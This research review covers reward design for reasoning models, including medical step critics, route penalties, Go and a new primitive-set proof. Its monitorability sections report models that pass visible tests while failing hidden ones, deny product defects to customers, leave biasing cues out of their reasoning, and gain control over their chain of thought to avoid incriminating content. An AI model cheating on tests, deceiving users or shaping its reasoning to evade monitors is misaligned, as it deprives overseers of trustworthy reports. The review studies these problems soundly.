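Majority voting accounts for most of the improvement over a single solution. Using the critic to weight the vote adds 3 to 5 points. Across seven medical benchmarks, the weighted vote averaged 73.5%, compared with 71.1% with MedS3, an earlier medical critic whose labels came from completions. A version of the new critic without retrieved passages also beat critics trained on completion labels, and adding the passages improved it further.

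The evidence for the critic as a training signal is much weaker. Fine-tuning on the solutions it scored highest lowered the accuracy of single solutions from 68.8% to 67.2%, and Yun and colleagues did not use its scores as a reward in reinforcement learning. They also measured only the accuracy of final answers, so their results do not show whether flawed explanations became less common among right answers. The published labelling instructions describe the solutions as wrong, so it is unclear how Yun and colleagues labelled the steps of solutions with right answers.

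This critic could still penalize unfamiliar reasoning, even though it does not compare a solution with an expert's sequence of steps. The search starts from one correct solution, so the passages it finds are likely to support that solution's approach. If another valid approach relies on a fact missing from those passages, the judge may mark the step that uses it as unsupported by evidence. R-AIRL's medical critic, which learned from agreement with the expert's answer, avoided this problem but had no access to medical texts.

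Later systems do use step scores in reinforcement learning. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) compares several judges for medical questions with images, including Med-PRM, and finds that step scores from most of them improve on ordinary GRPO. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, gave the best average results, so a judge's reasoning ability may matter more than medical specialization. *FaithMed* (2026) describes a reward based on the stages of evidence-based medicine. The judge scores searches on how well they acquire evidence and later steps on how well they appraise and apply it. It compares each step with alternatives written at a similar point with similar evidence, which leaves the model free to choose what to investigate.

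### Three reasons to follow a guideline

A doctor may follow a guideline because it summarizes the evidence, because it makes the decision easy for others to review, or because an employer or a law requires it. The consequences of departing from the guideline depend on which of these reasons apply.

If a guideline matters because it summarizes evidence, a doctor who departs from it is at fault if the departure ignores that evidence. A doctor who knows of a newer trial, or who sees that the patient differs from the people in the original trials, may have better grounds for a decision than the guideline offers. A familiar procedure also saves reviewers effort. A colleague who takes over at night can quickly see what the first doctor did and what should come next. An unexplained departure removes that benefit, but a sentence of explanation can restore most of it.

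A professional requirement is different because it applies to the procedure itself. If a hospital requires two people to check a bag of blood against the patient's identity, a nurse who skips the check is at fault even when the blood is right. A developer can reasonably penalize a model for skipping such a step, whether or not the omission did harm.

Clinical guidelines rarely have this status. *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines*, which discusses their role in legal disputes, describes them as "corridors for action" that are not legally binding. On this account, departing from a guideline counts as a treatment error only if the guideline represents the current standard and nothing about the individual case justifies the departure. The article strongly recommends that doctors record their reasons for departing, because the record can later show that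 they knew the guideline and had a reason to set it aside.

Some training rewards treat resemblance to a reference as a merit in itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) is about choosing medical scans under criteria from the American College of Radiology. One version of its reward multiplies a score for the right answer, 0 or 1, by the similarity between the model's reasoning and reference reasoning prepared in advance. A correct recommendation with a different but valid argument therefore earns less, which is a route penalty. *MedCEG* (2025) rewards reasoning for covering the clinical concepts in a reference graph of evidence. This would penalize a model that ignored a crucial finding, but it could also penalize a doctor's shortcut in which one decisive test makes the other findings unnecessary.

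### When doctors depart from guidelines

The case against penalizing departures is that guidelines become outdated, sometimes conflict with each other and fit some patients badly. In *Management of chronic spontaneous urticaria*, a worldwide survey about a form of persistent hives, 339 physicians (30%) either followed no guideline or deviated from the one they used. Of these, 29.8% said the recommendations oversimplified the disease, 8.2% said they were revised too rarely and 3.8% said guidelines conflicted. The most common reason, given by 43.9%, was reliance on their own clinical experience.

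These answers show why doctors depart from guidelines but don't establish whether they are right to. A reviewer can check whether a guideline is out of date but has little way to check an appeal to experience. Departures in breast cancer care look more defensible. *Healthcare providers' adherence to breast cancer guidelines in Europe* cites a hospital setting where software routinely showed doctors the guideline's recommendation. The doctors knowingly departed from it mainly where scientific evidence was lacking, such as in decisions before surgery in elderly patients.

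Other departures are mistakes. *Patient and physician related factors of adherence to evidence based guidelines* examined drug treatment for diabetes and heart disease, and found that care failed to meet about a sixth of the quality indicators. Doctors most often departed from guidelines because they wrongly believed the patient did not need the drug. A model trained to accept every departure as expert judgement would learn these errors too.

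Written reasons may help to separate the two kinds. In a 2010 study by Stephen Persell and colleagues, doctors at one medical centre could enter a reason for not following a computer's advice, and a panel of their peers reviewed the reasons. According to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*, the panel judged 94% of 650 exceptions appropriate. If all the others were inappropriate, a blanket penalty would be worthwhile only if one bad exception did at least about 16 times as much harm as discouraging a good one.

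This ratio covers only doctors who recorded a reason. Those who forgot a drug or misunderstood its purpose had no exception to record. The ratio may also depend on incentives, since Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* quotes the researchers' warning that the findings could differ if money were at stake. Reinforcement learning always rewards a model for some answers over others, and Anthropic's experiments with hints found that models can learn to invent arguments for whatever answer earns reward. Developers should therefore expect a trained model to give more invalid reasons than Persell and colleagues found among doctors.

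### Aspirin for a patient who cannot take it

*Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* gives a simple example of a justified departure. Heart attack patients should normally receive aspirin on admission, but not if they are allergic to it. The article warns against counting it as a failure when allergic patients don't receive aspirin.

Suppose a 58-year-old man arrives with a heart attack, and his record shows that aspirin once made his throat swell. The table shows four possible replies from a model. The outcome reward depends only on whether the model withholds aspirin, and the route penalty depends only on whether it follows the standard. The last column gives the verdict of a critic that asks for a reason and checks it.

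| Reply | Outcome reward | Route penalty | Critic that asks for a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give aspirin." | 0 | None | Rejects: the reply ignores the allergy |
| "Withhold aspirin, because it has made his throat swell. Give clopidogrel and tell the cardiologist." | 1 | Penalized | Accepts |
| "Withhold aspirin." | 1 | Penalized | Rejects: no reason |
| "Withhold aspirin, because it does not help in a heart attack." | 1 | Penalized | Rejects: the reason is false |

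The outcome reward is the same whether the model withholds aspirin because of the allergy or for the false reason. A model that learned the false reason would also withhold aspirin from the next patient, who may have no allergy and need the drug. The route penalty discourages the false reason, but it discourages the correct one equally and favours giving aspirin, which could kill the allergic patient.

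A developer could avoid the difficulty by removing exceptional patients from the training data, but the model would then get no practice at recognizing them. The article on quality indicators makes a similar objection to excluding these patients when measuring hospitals, since doctors then get no credit for recognizing exceptions.

### Asking for a reason before penalizing the departure

The medical evidence supports a training rule that, where a guideline is not a strict requirement, the critic should require a reason for departing from it before penalizing the departure. The reason should cite a fact that the patient's record confirms and that bears on the recommendation. If the guideline recommends aspirin, a recorded aspirin allergy would qualify, but an unrecorded allergy or the patient's eye colour would not. When the model follows a guideline, the critic should also check that the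 guideline applies, because otherwise the model could give aspirin to everyone without being challenged.

This rule is easier for the critic to apply than a full validity check, because when nobody can verify the whole argument, the critic can treat the guideline as the default and concentrate on the point where the model departs from it. But the critic would still make mistakes, and these would discourage some good departures. Suppose that a right decision scores 1, an unjustified departure is penalized 0.5, and the critic wrongly rejects one valid reason in five. A model with a valid reason then loses 0.1 on average by departing, so it gains from departing only if that raises the chance of a right decision by more than 10 percentage points. If every departure were penalized 0.5, the chance would have to rise by more than 50 percentage points.

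No training study appears to have tested the rule. The closest is *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026), which used the records of 950 patients. The model starts with a one-line summary of a patient, requests further information and recommends a first treatment. A judge then compares its work with what the patient's oncologist decided and why, giving up to 5 points each for information gathering, treatment and reasoning. Chen and colleagues used the oncologists' decisions and reasons as the reference, rather than published guidelines, because practice often deviates from guidelines and they wanted the model to learn from those deviations.

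Training raised the model's average reward by 79.6%, to a level 18.8% above that of GPT-5.2. Since Chen and colleagues measured success with the same kind of reward, the gain shows closer agreement with oncologists' records, not necessarily better treatment. The reward also compares the model with the oncologist instead of the guideline, so the problem of penalizing departures remains. The judge can give substantial credit to clinically equivalent treatments, but no part of the reward assesses whether the model had a good reason to disagree. A model that gathered the right information, reasoned well and chose a defensible treatment of another class would receive 0.73 if it scored 1 for treatment and 5 for each of the other two, while a match on every count would receive 1.

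Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, show that a reward for process need not impose a fixed order. They trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model on simulated patients. With an outcome reward, the model often committed to an answer too early. In one case of dangerous abdominal pain, it stopped after a single finding. A model that also earned credit for questions that reduced uncertainty asked for four findings and chose the right emergency treatment, although its sequence differed from the best possible strategy. However, the held-out diagnostic set contained only two high-risk cases, and the model earned credit for asking useful questions, not for explaining a departure.

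A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, penalizing one for every departure from a guideline and the other only for departures without an accepted reason. Both copies would then treat new patients, some who fit the guideline and some who do not. Doctors who had not seen the critic's verdicts would judge the copies' decisions and reasons.

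## Readable reasoning as evidence for overseers

When a model gives a reason for departing from a guideline, the doctor who reads it learns something about the model only if that reason influenced the decision. The same is true for anyone who oversees a model by reading its chain of thought. A model can write a clear, expert argument that had no influence on its answer. This weakens one argument for a route penalty, which is that a model that reasons like an expert should be easier to oversee because expert reasoning is easy to follow.

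### A sound argument that explains nothing

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave models a question about a 15-year-old who takes sertraline and haloperidol. After surgery, the patient develops rigid muscles, a temperature of 39.1°C and very high carbon dioxide in the breath. The right treatment is dantrolene, but the researchers added a sentence claiming that doctors most frequently choose cyproheptadine. The open model Qwen3-8B chose cyproheptadine and cited the added sentence as its reason. A copy the researchers had trained to reason briefly made the same choice but gave a clinical argument for it. Such an argument is easy to make because cyproheptadine treats serotonin syndrome, a reaction to drugs like sertraline that also causes fever and rigidity.

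Now suppose that the added sentence had named dantrolene, and that the model would have chosen whichever drug the sentence named. The model could still write that these signs after an anaesthetic point to malignant hyperthermia, which dantrolene treats. An expert would write the same argument. The argument would pass a validity check and incur no route penalty, but it would not have influenced the model's answer.

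This argument is highly legible but unfaithful, because it does not describe what produced the answer. Its monitorability depends on what the overseer wants to know. An overseer can use it to predict which drug the model will recommend, but not to find out whether the model gives in to claims about popular opinion. An overseer who can't tell may trust the model with the next patient.

A route penalty can make a model's written reasoning easier to read, but in the experiments with hints and causal importance, models often didn't rely on the steps they wrote.

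### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Developers may still want to intervene, because an outcome reward gives a model no incentive to keep its reasoning readable. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to reward solutions that a much weaker model could check. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school word problems with known answers, and a small model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be right. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

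In each round of training, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then played one of two randomly assigned roles. The helpful role rewarded it for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky role rewarded it for incorrect solutions that did the same. The next round's verifier also trained on these new solutions, so it gradually learned not to be fooled by the incorrect ones.

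Ideally, the helpful prover is always right, the verifier always accepts its solutions, and no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a suitable equilibrium of the game has these properties if provers can be any deterministic function. Real language models don't meet that assumption, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

The reward that worked best puts being convincing ahead of being correct. In the helpful role, a correct solution that the verifier scores 0.5 above its group's average earns 0.5, and a wrong one with the same score earns −0.5. Any solution at or below the average earns −1, even if it is correct. If the verifier underrated a correct solution that used an unfamiliar method, that solution could therefore earn less than a convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues did not look for such cases, and solutions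 to school problems are too standardized to reveal many. An alternative reward that put correctness first trained less well.

Kirchner and colleagues measured legibility by giving human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. Training with an outcome reward alone produced the most accurate prover, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. After training against the verifier, the helpful prover's solutions were as legible as the starting model's. It solved many more problems than the starting model but fewer than the outcome-trained prover. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

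The result depends on the size gap between the prover and the verifier. Training became unstable and the solutions hard to read when the verifier was another ten times smaller, while a verifier as large as the prover led to high accuracy but poor legibility. The training also produces a sneaky prover whose errors become subtler. In a pilot test with some design flaws, contractors caught fewer of these errors in later rounds.

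This experiment provides some direct evidence about expert imitation. The starting model had trained lightly on mathematical text that included human-written proofs and derivations, and its solutions were easier to judge than those of the outcome-trained prover. This fits the claim that staying near human solutions preserves legibility. However, Kirchner and colleagues did not test the legibility of a model trained without such text, so their results do not show whether the human derivations made the difference. Every run also included a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. This penalty did not keep the outcome-trained solutions readable, although a stronger one might have.

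Legibility is also all that they measured, so the argument for dantrolene would get full marks.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Later work aims to strengthen the link between reasoning and conduct. In *Monitorability is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out that training shapes a chain of thought to help produce a high-reward output, but a monitor reads it for a different purpose. Information that matters only to the monitor can therefore disappear without any loss of reward. Because developers rarely know in advance what misconduct to look for, Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning for being informative about the output in general.

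Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output. The quantity they want to raise is I(O; Z | X), the information that the reasoning adds about the output for someone who already has the prompt. To estimate it, they sample n attempts at the same prompt and ask how probable each output is after its own reasoning, compared with its average probability after the reasoning of all n attempts:

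r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) × Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))].

Here π is the model's probability and |o_i| is the number of tokens in the output. Suppose one of four attempts gives a one-token answer. If that answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three attempts, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.10. If the model settled on the answer before reasoning, the probability may be 0.9 after all four sets of reasoning, making the reward 0.

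Four sound derivations of the same answer would also earn 0, because they all make the answer equally probable. When the output is a bare answer and the model always gives the same one, this reward can't distinguish sound reasoning from reasoning that has no effect on the answer. The reward is more useful when the model's behavior varies between attempts, such as when it sometimes cheats.

As a safeguard, Anwar and colleagues cap the reward for the most informative quarter of attempts, so that training concentrates on improving the rest. They also limit how much the output following a given chain of thought can change. Without this limit, a model could raise its score by giving ordinary sentences a private meaning.

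The objective does not require an expert route, labels for misconduct or verdicts from a monitor. It does not penalize a model for solving a problem in an unusual way, as long as the model's reasoning indicates what it will do.

### Three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tested the objective on three models whose reasoning had become less informative during earlier training. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that they had trained to reason in fewer tokens. Another language model rated its reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for whether it contained everything needed to reach the output. Training for shorter reasoning had lowered the combined score from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Training with the new objective recovered 56.3% of this loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. It recovered 42.4% of the loss on MMLU-Pro and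 23.6% on AIME. Anwar and colleagues summarize their results as recovering "most or all" of the lost monitorability, which overstates the results on MMLU-Pro and AIME. The recovery on GPQA-Diamond was also less than 0.2 points on the scale.

The other two models had learned to conceal misconduct. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote programs that passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones, and a version of GPT-OSS-120B denied known product defects when answering customers' questions.

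| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that passed the hidden tests | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating programs that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Replies that denied a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating programs, but undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%, mainly because the model cheated less often. Anwar and colleagues traced this improvement to its reasoning. The model had begun to write chains of thought that would have led even its earlier version to write correct code. Much of the benefit therefore came from the model cheating less rather than describing its cheating more openly. Without the limit on outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating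 programs, but it wrongly flagged 20.1% of the others, and only 20.7% of programs passed the hidden tests.

The training also helped undamaged models. On three sets of harmful requests, it made one monitor 5 to 11 percentage points better at predicting whether a response would be safe. There is weaker evidence that the training made answers depend more on the reasoning. For the shortened GPT-OSS-120B, the share of chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly shifted the probability of the answer rose from 37.4% to 41.9%, a change well within the uncertainty of either figure. Reasoning can therefore become a better predictor of a model's behavior without much change in its effect on the answer.

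Anwar and colleagues caution that these are controlled test cases. They have not shown that the gains extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger models, or that the gains persist under further training or new pressure to evade a monitor.

### Leaving the chain of thought alone

Optimizing a model's reasoning against a monitor can weaken the link between what the model writes and what it does. For this reason, OpenAI advised developers in March 2025 not to put strong optimization pressure on the chains of thought of their most advanced models, and to leave those chains of thought unrestricted for monitoring. The blogger thezvi quotes this advice in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

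In practice, this means hiding the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model's work during training. Developers have sometimes failed to do this. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI built a system to detect such exposure and found that graders had received the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Anthropic made a similar mistake with about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier exposure for Opus 4, which Anthropic attributed to miscommunication.

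OpenAI concluded that its mistake probably did little harm. The graders' scores were much the same with and without access to the reasoning, and a general measure of monitorability stayed roughly constant. Redwood's reviewer mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the concern the disclosure raised. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous aim in one affected attempt out of a thousand, and the grader gave a lower score only for that attempt, the model might learn to stop mentioning the aim while the general measure stayed the same.

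A route penalty on the chain of thought would be a much stronger pressure of this kind. An expert's worked solution contains no admissions of cheating and no mention of dangerous aims, so any such sentence is a departure. The penalty would apply to every attempt, and an admission would lower the model's reward whether or not its conduct improved. In the question about the feverish patient, a doctor's solution would not cite a claim about what most doctors choose, so the penalty would also apply to the sentence in which Qwen3-8B disclosed that claim's influence.

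### Restraint has not been enough

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. If OpenAI kept its graders from seeing Astra's reasoning, that was not enough to keep the reasoning monitorable.

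Models quickly became better at controlling how they write their reasoning. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking could follow instructions about how to write its reasoning in 0.3% of cases. The accompanying study found that training with an outcome reward made models worse at this, which seemed to favour leaving the reasoning alone. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives later figures of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. These three figures are comparable with each other but not with the 0.3%, because they come from shorter chains of thought, which are easier to control.

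OpenAI notes, however, that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of messages hidden in innocent text. It also reports that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can therefore behave better on average while its reasoning becomes weaker evidence of its behavior.

Rewards are only one cause of the decline. Inc. Russia reports that a later OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to Astra found that newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps. The study linked this to growing ability, architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation. Astra uses looped transformers, which can run the same layers repeatedly and so do more computation before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried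 about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, asked the company to lead an industry standard on monitorability. A route penalty would not help with unwritten reasoning, since it acts only on what the model writes.

OpenAI has since begun evaluating monitorability during training and again before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It has also released evaluation datasets and code so that other developers can report the same measures. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects methods for auditing models to deteriorate further. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he proposed that developers agree on limits to their models' development and not cross them until they reach a milestone such as a successor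 to chain-of-thought monitors.

### Pressure on length

Rewards for brevity, which are meant to save computation, are a useful test of whether all pressure on reasoning does harm, because they don't specify what the reasoning should contain. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three open models on competition mathematics with three such rewards. ThinkPrune cuts off any response at a fixed length, so it puts no further pressure on responses that are already short. L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalizes responses that are longer or shorter. A group length penalty rewards correct answers for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

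They measured faithfulness by how well the reasoning helps another model to predict answers to similar questions. If the predictor is right a fraction a₀ of the time without the reasoning and a₁ with it, the score is

(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

A rise from 70% to 80%, for example, closes a third of the gap to perfect prediction, so it scores 33%. The untrained models scored between 29.8% and 38.4%. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, and L1 roughly halved it for Olmo3-7B. But ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% without lowering its score. The group penalty shortened it by 65% and raised the score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

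Most of the losses came from less consistent answers rather than missing explanations. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training with a medium L1 target, it still described raised glucose as the main risk factor, but it predicted diabetes for about half of the patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of those with normal levels. The score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8% because the model's predictions no longer reliably followed its stated reasoning. Comparing that reasoning with a doctor's would hardly reveal the change, since a doctor would also look at glucose.

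Monitorability held up better. The researchers added biasing cues to the prompts and tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a cue had changed the answer. When the cue was a user's own opinion, no trained model fell more than 0.08 below its original score, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For cues in medical questions, like the one about cyproheptadine, most losses were 0.1 or less. The exception was the shortest L1 target, under which all three models lost more than 0.2. Under that target, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B's reasoning ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with its own clinical conclusion.

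The effect of a reward on oversight thus depends on the kind of pressure, its strength and what the overseer wants to find out. The harm from training against a monitor and the mild effects of some length rewards are not enough to establish whether a route penalty would harm oversight.

### Evidence about imitation itself

Very little of this evidence directly concerns expert imitation. Kirchner and colleagues' starting model suggests that training on human derivations is associated with legible solutions. In the puzzle experiments, training on a few hundred traces from a stronger model made the answers depend more on the reasoning. Both results come from fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The verifier's score, the information objective, the length rewards and the accidental grading don't involve an expert's route, so they are relevant to a route penalty only by analogy. None of these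 studies penalized departures from an expert's route and then measured how well a monitor could predict the model's behavior.

Imitation also raises concerns about monitoring. Redwood's reviewer notes that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on earlier models' outputs, which could pass on reasoning that is already hard to monitor. A reader's comment on the review suggests that any fine-tuning on chains of thought might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice. The commenter is unsure how much this matters in practice, and neither concern is based on an experiment.

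A developer who wants expert-looking explanations can more safely score a separate solution written for the reader and leave the chain of thought unscored, much as Deng and colleagues' reward leaves private reasoning free. Kirchner and colleagues propose a similar split, in which one model reasons freely and another turns the result into a legible proof. They expect this to reduce the loss of accuracy, and they warn that direct pressure on the chain of thought could encourage a model to hide its intentions. Researchers have seen rewards for outputs change the reasoning as well, so the separation is imperfect. Redwood's reviewer thinks this effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. A developer who scores only the final solution would therefore still need to test whether the reasoning has become less informative.

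## Solutions that no expert had written: Go and research mathematics

A route penalty does the most harm where developers want a model to find methods that experts have missed, because it lowers the reward for finding them. Programs have found such methods in the board game Go and in research mathematics. Both fields have a way to confirm success without an expert's solution.

### Learning Go with and without human games

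In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game without studying any human play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compared it with a network of the same design trained to predict human moves.

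Each network takes a board position and returns a probability for every move and a forecast of who will win. To choose a move, the program searches ahead, using the network to decide which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. The search usually finds stronger moves than the network would alone. AlphaGo Zero began by moving at random and played millions of games against itself. Its network learned to match the search's move choices and to predict the winner. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better move choices to learn from.

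Apart from a term that keeps the network's parameters small, the researchers trained both networks to minimize

w(z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a, summed over all moves a.

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's forecast, p_a is the probability it gives to move a, and π_a is the target for that probability. The weight w was 1 for AlphaGo Zero and 0.01 for the human-trained network.

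AlphaGo Zero's targets came from the search. For the human-trained network, the target was 1 for the move the human chose and 0 for every other move, so the second term works like a route penalty. If the network gives the human's move a probability of 0.5, that term is 0.69, whether the remaining 0.5 goes to a blunder or to a better move.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Playing strength |
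|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | Lost to AlphaGo Zero within the latter's first 24 hours of training |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 49.0% | Beat AlphaGo Lee, which had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | Beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, 89–11 |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better but played worse. Silver and colleagues plot its rating without stating the number, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The network had learned from amateur games, and professional games might have produced a stronger imitator.

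AlphaGo Master shows that a program can learn from human examples and still become stronger than humans. It started from human games, improved through self-play and beat top professionals 60–0. Its later loss to AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence against learning from humans first, because Master also used hand-designed features that AlphaGo Zero did not.

### Why closeness to experts and strength came apart

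Prediction accuracy measures how often the move the network ranks highest is the one the professional played. It counts a match as correct even when the professional made a mistake, and it counts every other move as a miss, whether that move is a blunder, equally good or much better. AlphaGo Zero's training targets improved as the program improved, while the human moves stayed the same.

The larger, stronger version of AlphaGo Zero matched professionals' moves more often than the smaller one did, so departing from experts was not what made the program strong. During training, it rediscovered several standard corner sequences, then shifted to variations that Silver and colleagues describe as previously unknown. Some of its departures were bad, such as a weak corner move that it often played after 10 hours of training and later dropped. A penalty for distance from human play would have discouraged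 both that move and the new variations.

Silver and colleagues could let the program depart freely from expert play because the rules of Go determine who won, and a computer can score the final board without knowing what a professional would have played. Even so, they had to use a version of the rules that covers games stopped before the boundaries are settled, because human scoring is not well defined for those positions. To save time, the program resigned games that looked lost, but the researchers turned resignation off in 10% of games to check that the program rarely gave up games it could have won.

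A win doesn't prove that every move was good, since the opponent may have blundered. Playing many games reduces the effect of such luck, and a new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games. A win through unsound play also does little harm in Go, because it wastes only a practice game and nobody relies on the program's reasons.

### A new route to a conjecture from 1966

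A mathematical proof can be as decisive as the final score in a game of Go. A result from April 2026 concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. For example, {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {3, 6} is not. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős gave each primitive set a score by adding up 1/(a log a) over its members a. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least x, the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had proved the best bound before 2026, about 1.399.

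Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. The model's solution used a formula well known in related areas that nobody had thought to apply to this kind of question. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* quotes Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, on why people had missed it. He said that everyone who worked on the problem had begun with the same standard sequence of moves and had made "a slight wrong turn at move one".

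*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains both approaches in terms of divisibility chains, in which each number divides the next, as in 1, 2, 4, 12. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any chain. If a random process generates the chain, the probabilities that it passes through each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. If that probability is close to 1/(n log n) for every large number n, the set's score is at most about 1, as the conjecture requires.

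The difficulty is to find a suitable process. In retrospect, Alexeev and colleagues see one particular process behind much of the earlier work, which divides a number by its largest prime factor again and again. From 12 it always goes to 4, then 2, then 1. The new process chooses its divisor at random. It moves from n to n/q with probability

Λ(q)/log n,

where Λ(q), the von Mangoldt function, is log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. These probabilities add up to 1 because the values of Λ for all the divisors of n add up to log n, a basic identity in number theory.

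| Move from 12 | Divisor q | Λ(q) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 6 | 2 | log 2 | 0.28 |
| To 4 | 3 | log 3 | 0.44 |
| To 3 | 4 | log 2 | 0.28 |

For the primitive set {4, 6}, the chance of passing through 4 is 0.44 and the chance of passing through 6 is 0.28. These chances add up to 0.72, which is below 1. No chain can visit both numbers, because neither divides the other.

One of the proofs by Alexeev and colleagues reverses the process so that it climbs from 1. It then passes through a large number n with a probability very close to 1/(n log n), and the conjecture follows. The same argument with the older process gives a bound of only about 1.78, and it can do no better because it also applies to a broader class of sets for which 1.78 is the true limit. Lichtman needed other ideas to lower the bound to 1.399. A reward for following the standard opening would have favoured an argument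 that could not reach 1 by itself, and penalized the new proof from its first step.

Several people and programs checked the result. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that Lichtman and Nat Sothanaphan interpreted the model's proof and rewrote it in readable form. Alexeev and colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, wrote and reviewed the final proofs, and the company Math Inc. produced a version that a computer could verify. Alexeev works at OpenAI, so the group is not entirely independent of the model's developer, but Lichtman had set the previous record with the older approach and was well placed to find a flaw.

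Alexeev and colleagues also used the method to prove another conjecture from 1966 and a revised form of one by William Banks and Greg Martin. It also let them shorten Lichtman's own proof that the primes have the highest score of any primitive set. Models helped with these proofs too, though people supplied some of the main ideas. Tao told Scientific American that the long-term significance is still undecided.

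### How often models find something new

Many results by models are less original. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the January 2026 solutions to Erdős problems are generally regarded as "low-hanging fruit". One of those problems had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Others were open but were solved with known methods.

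A stronger example followed in May, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and related techniques solved other important problems within days.

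The examples from Go and mathematics show that valuable departures from expert routes exist, but not how common they are or how many discoveries a route penalty would have prevented. Silver and colleagues did not count the new strategies that each of their networks found, and nobody has trained a second copy of GPT-5.4 Pro with such a penalty and given it the same problem. GPT-5.4 Pro also relied a good deal on experts' work, since it presumably learned the von Mangoldt identity from human writing.

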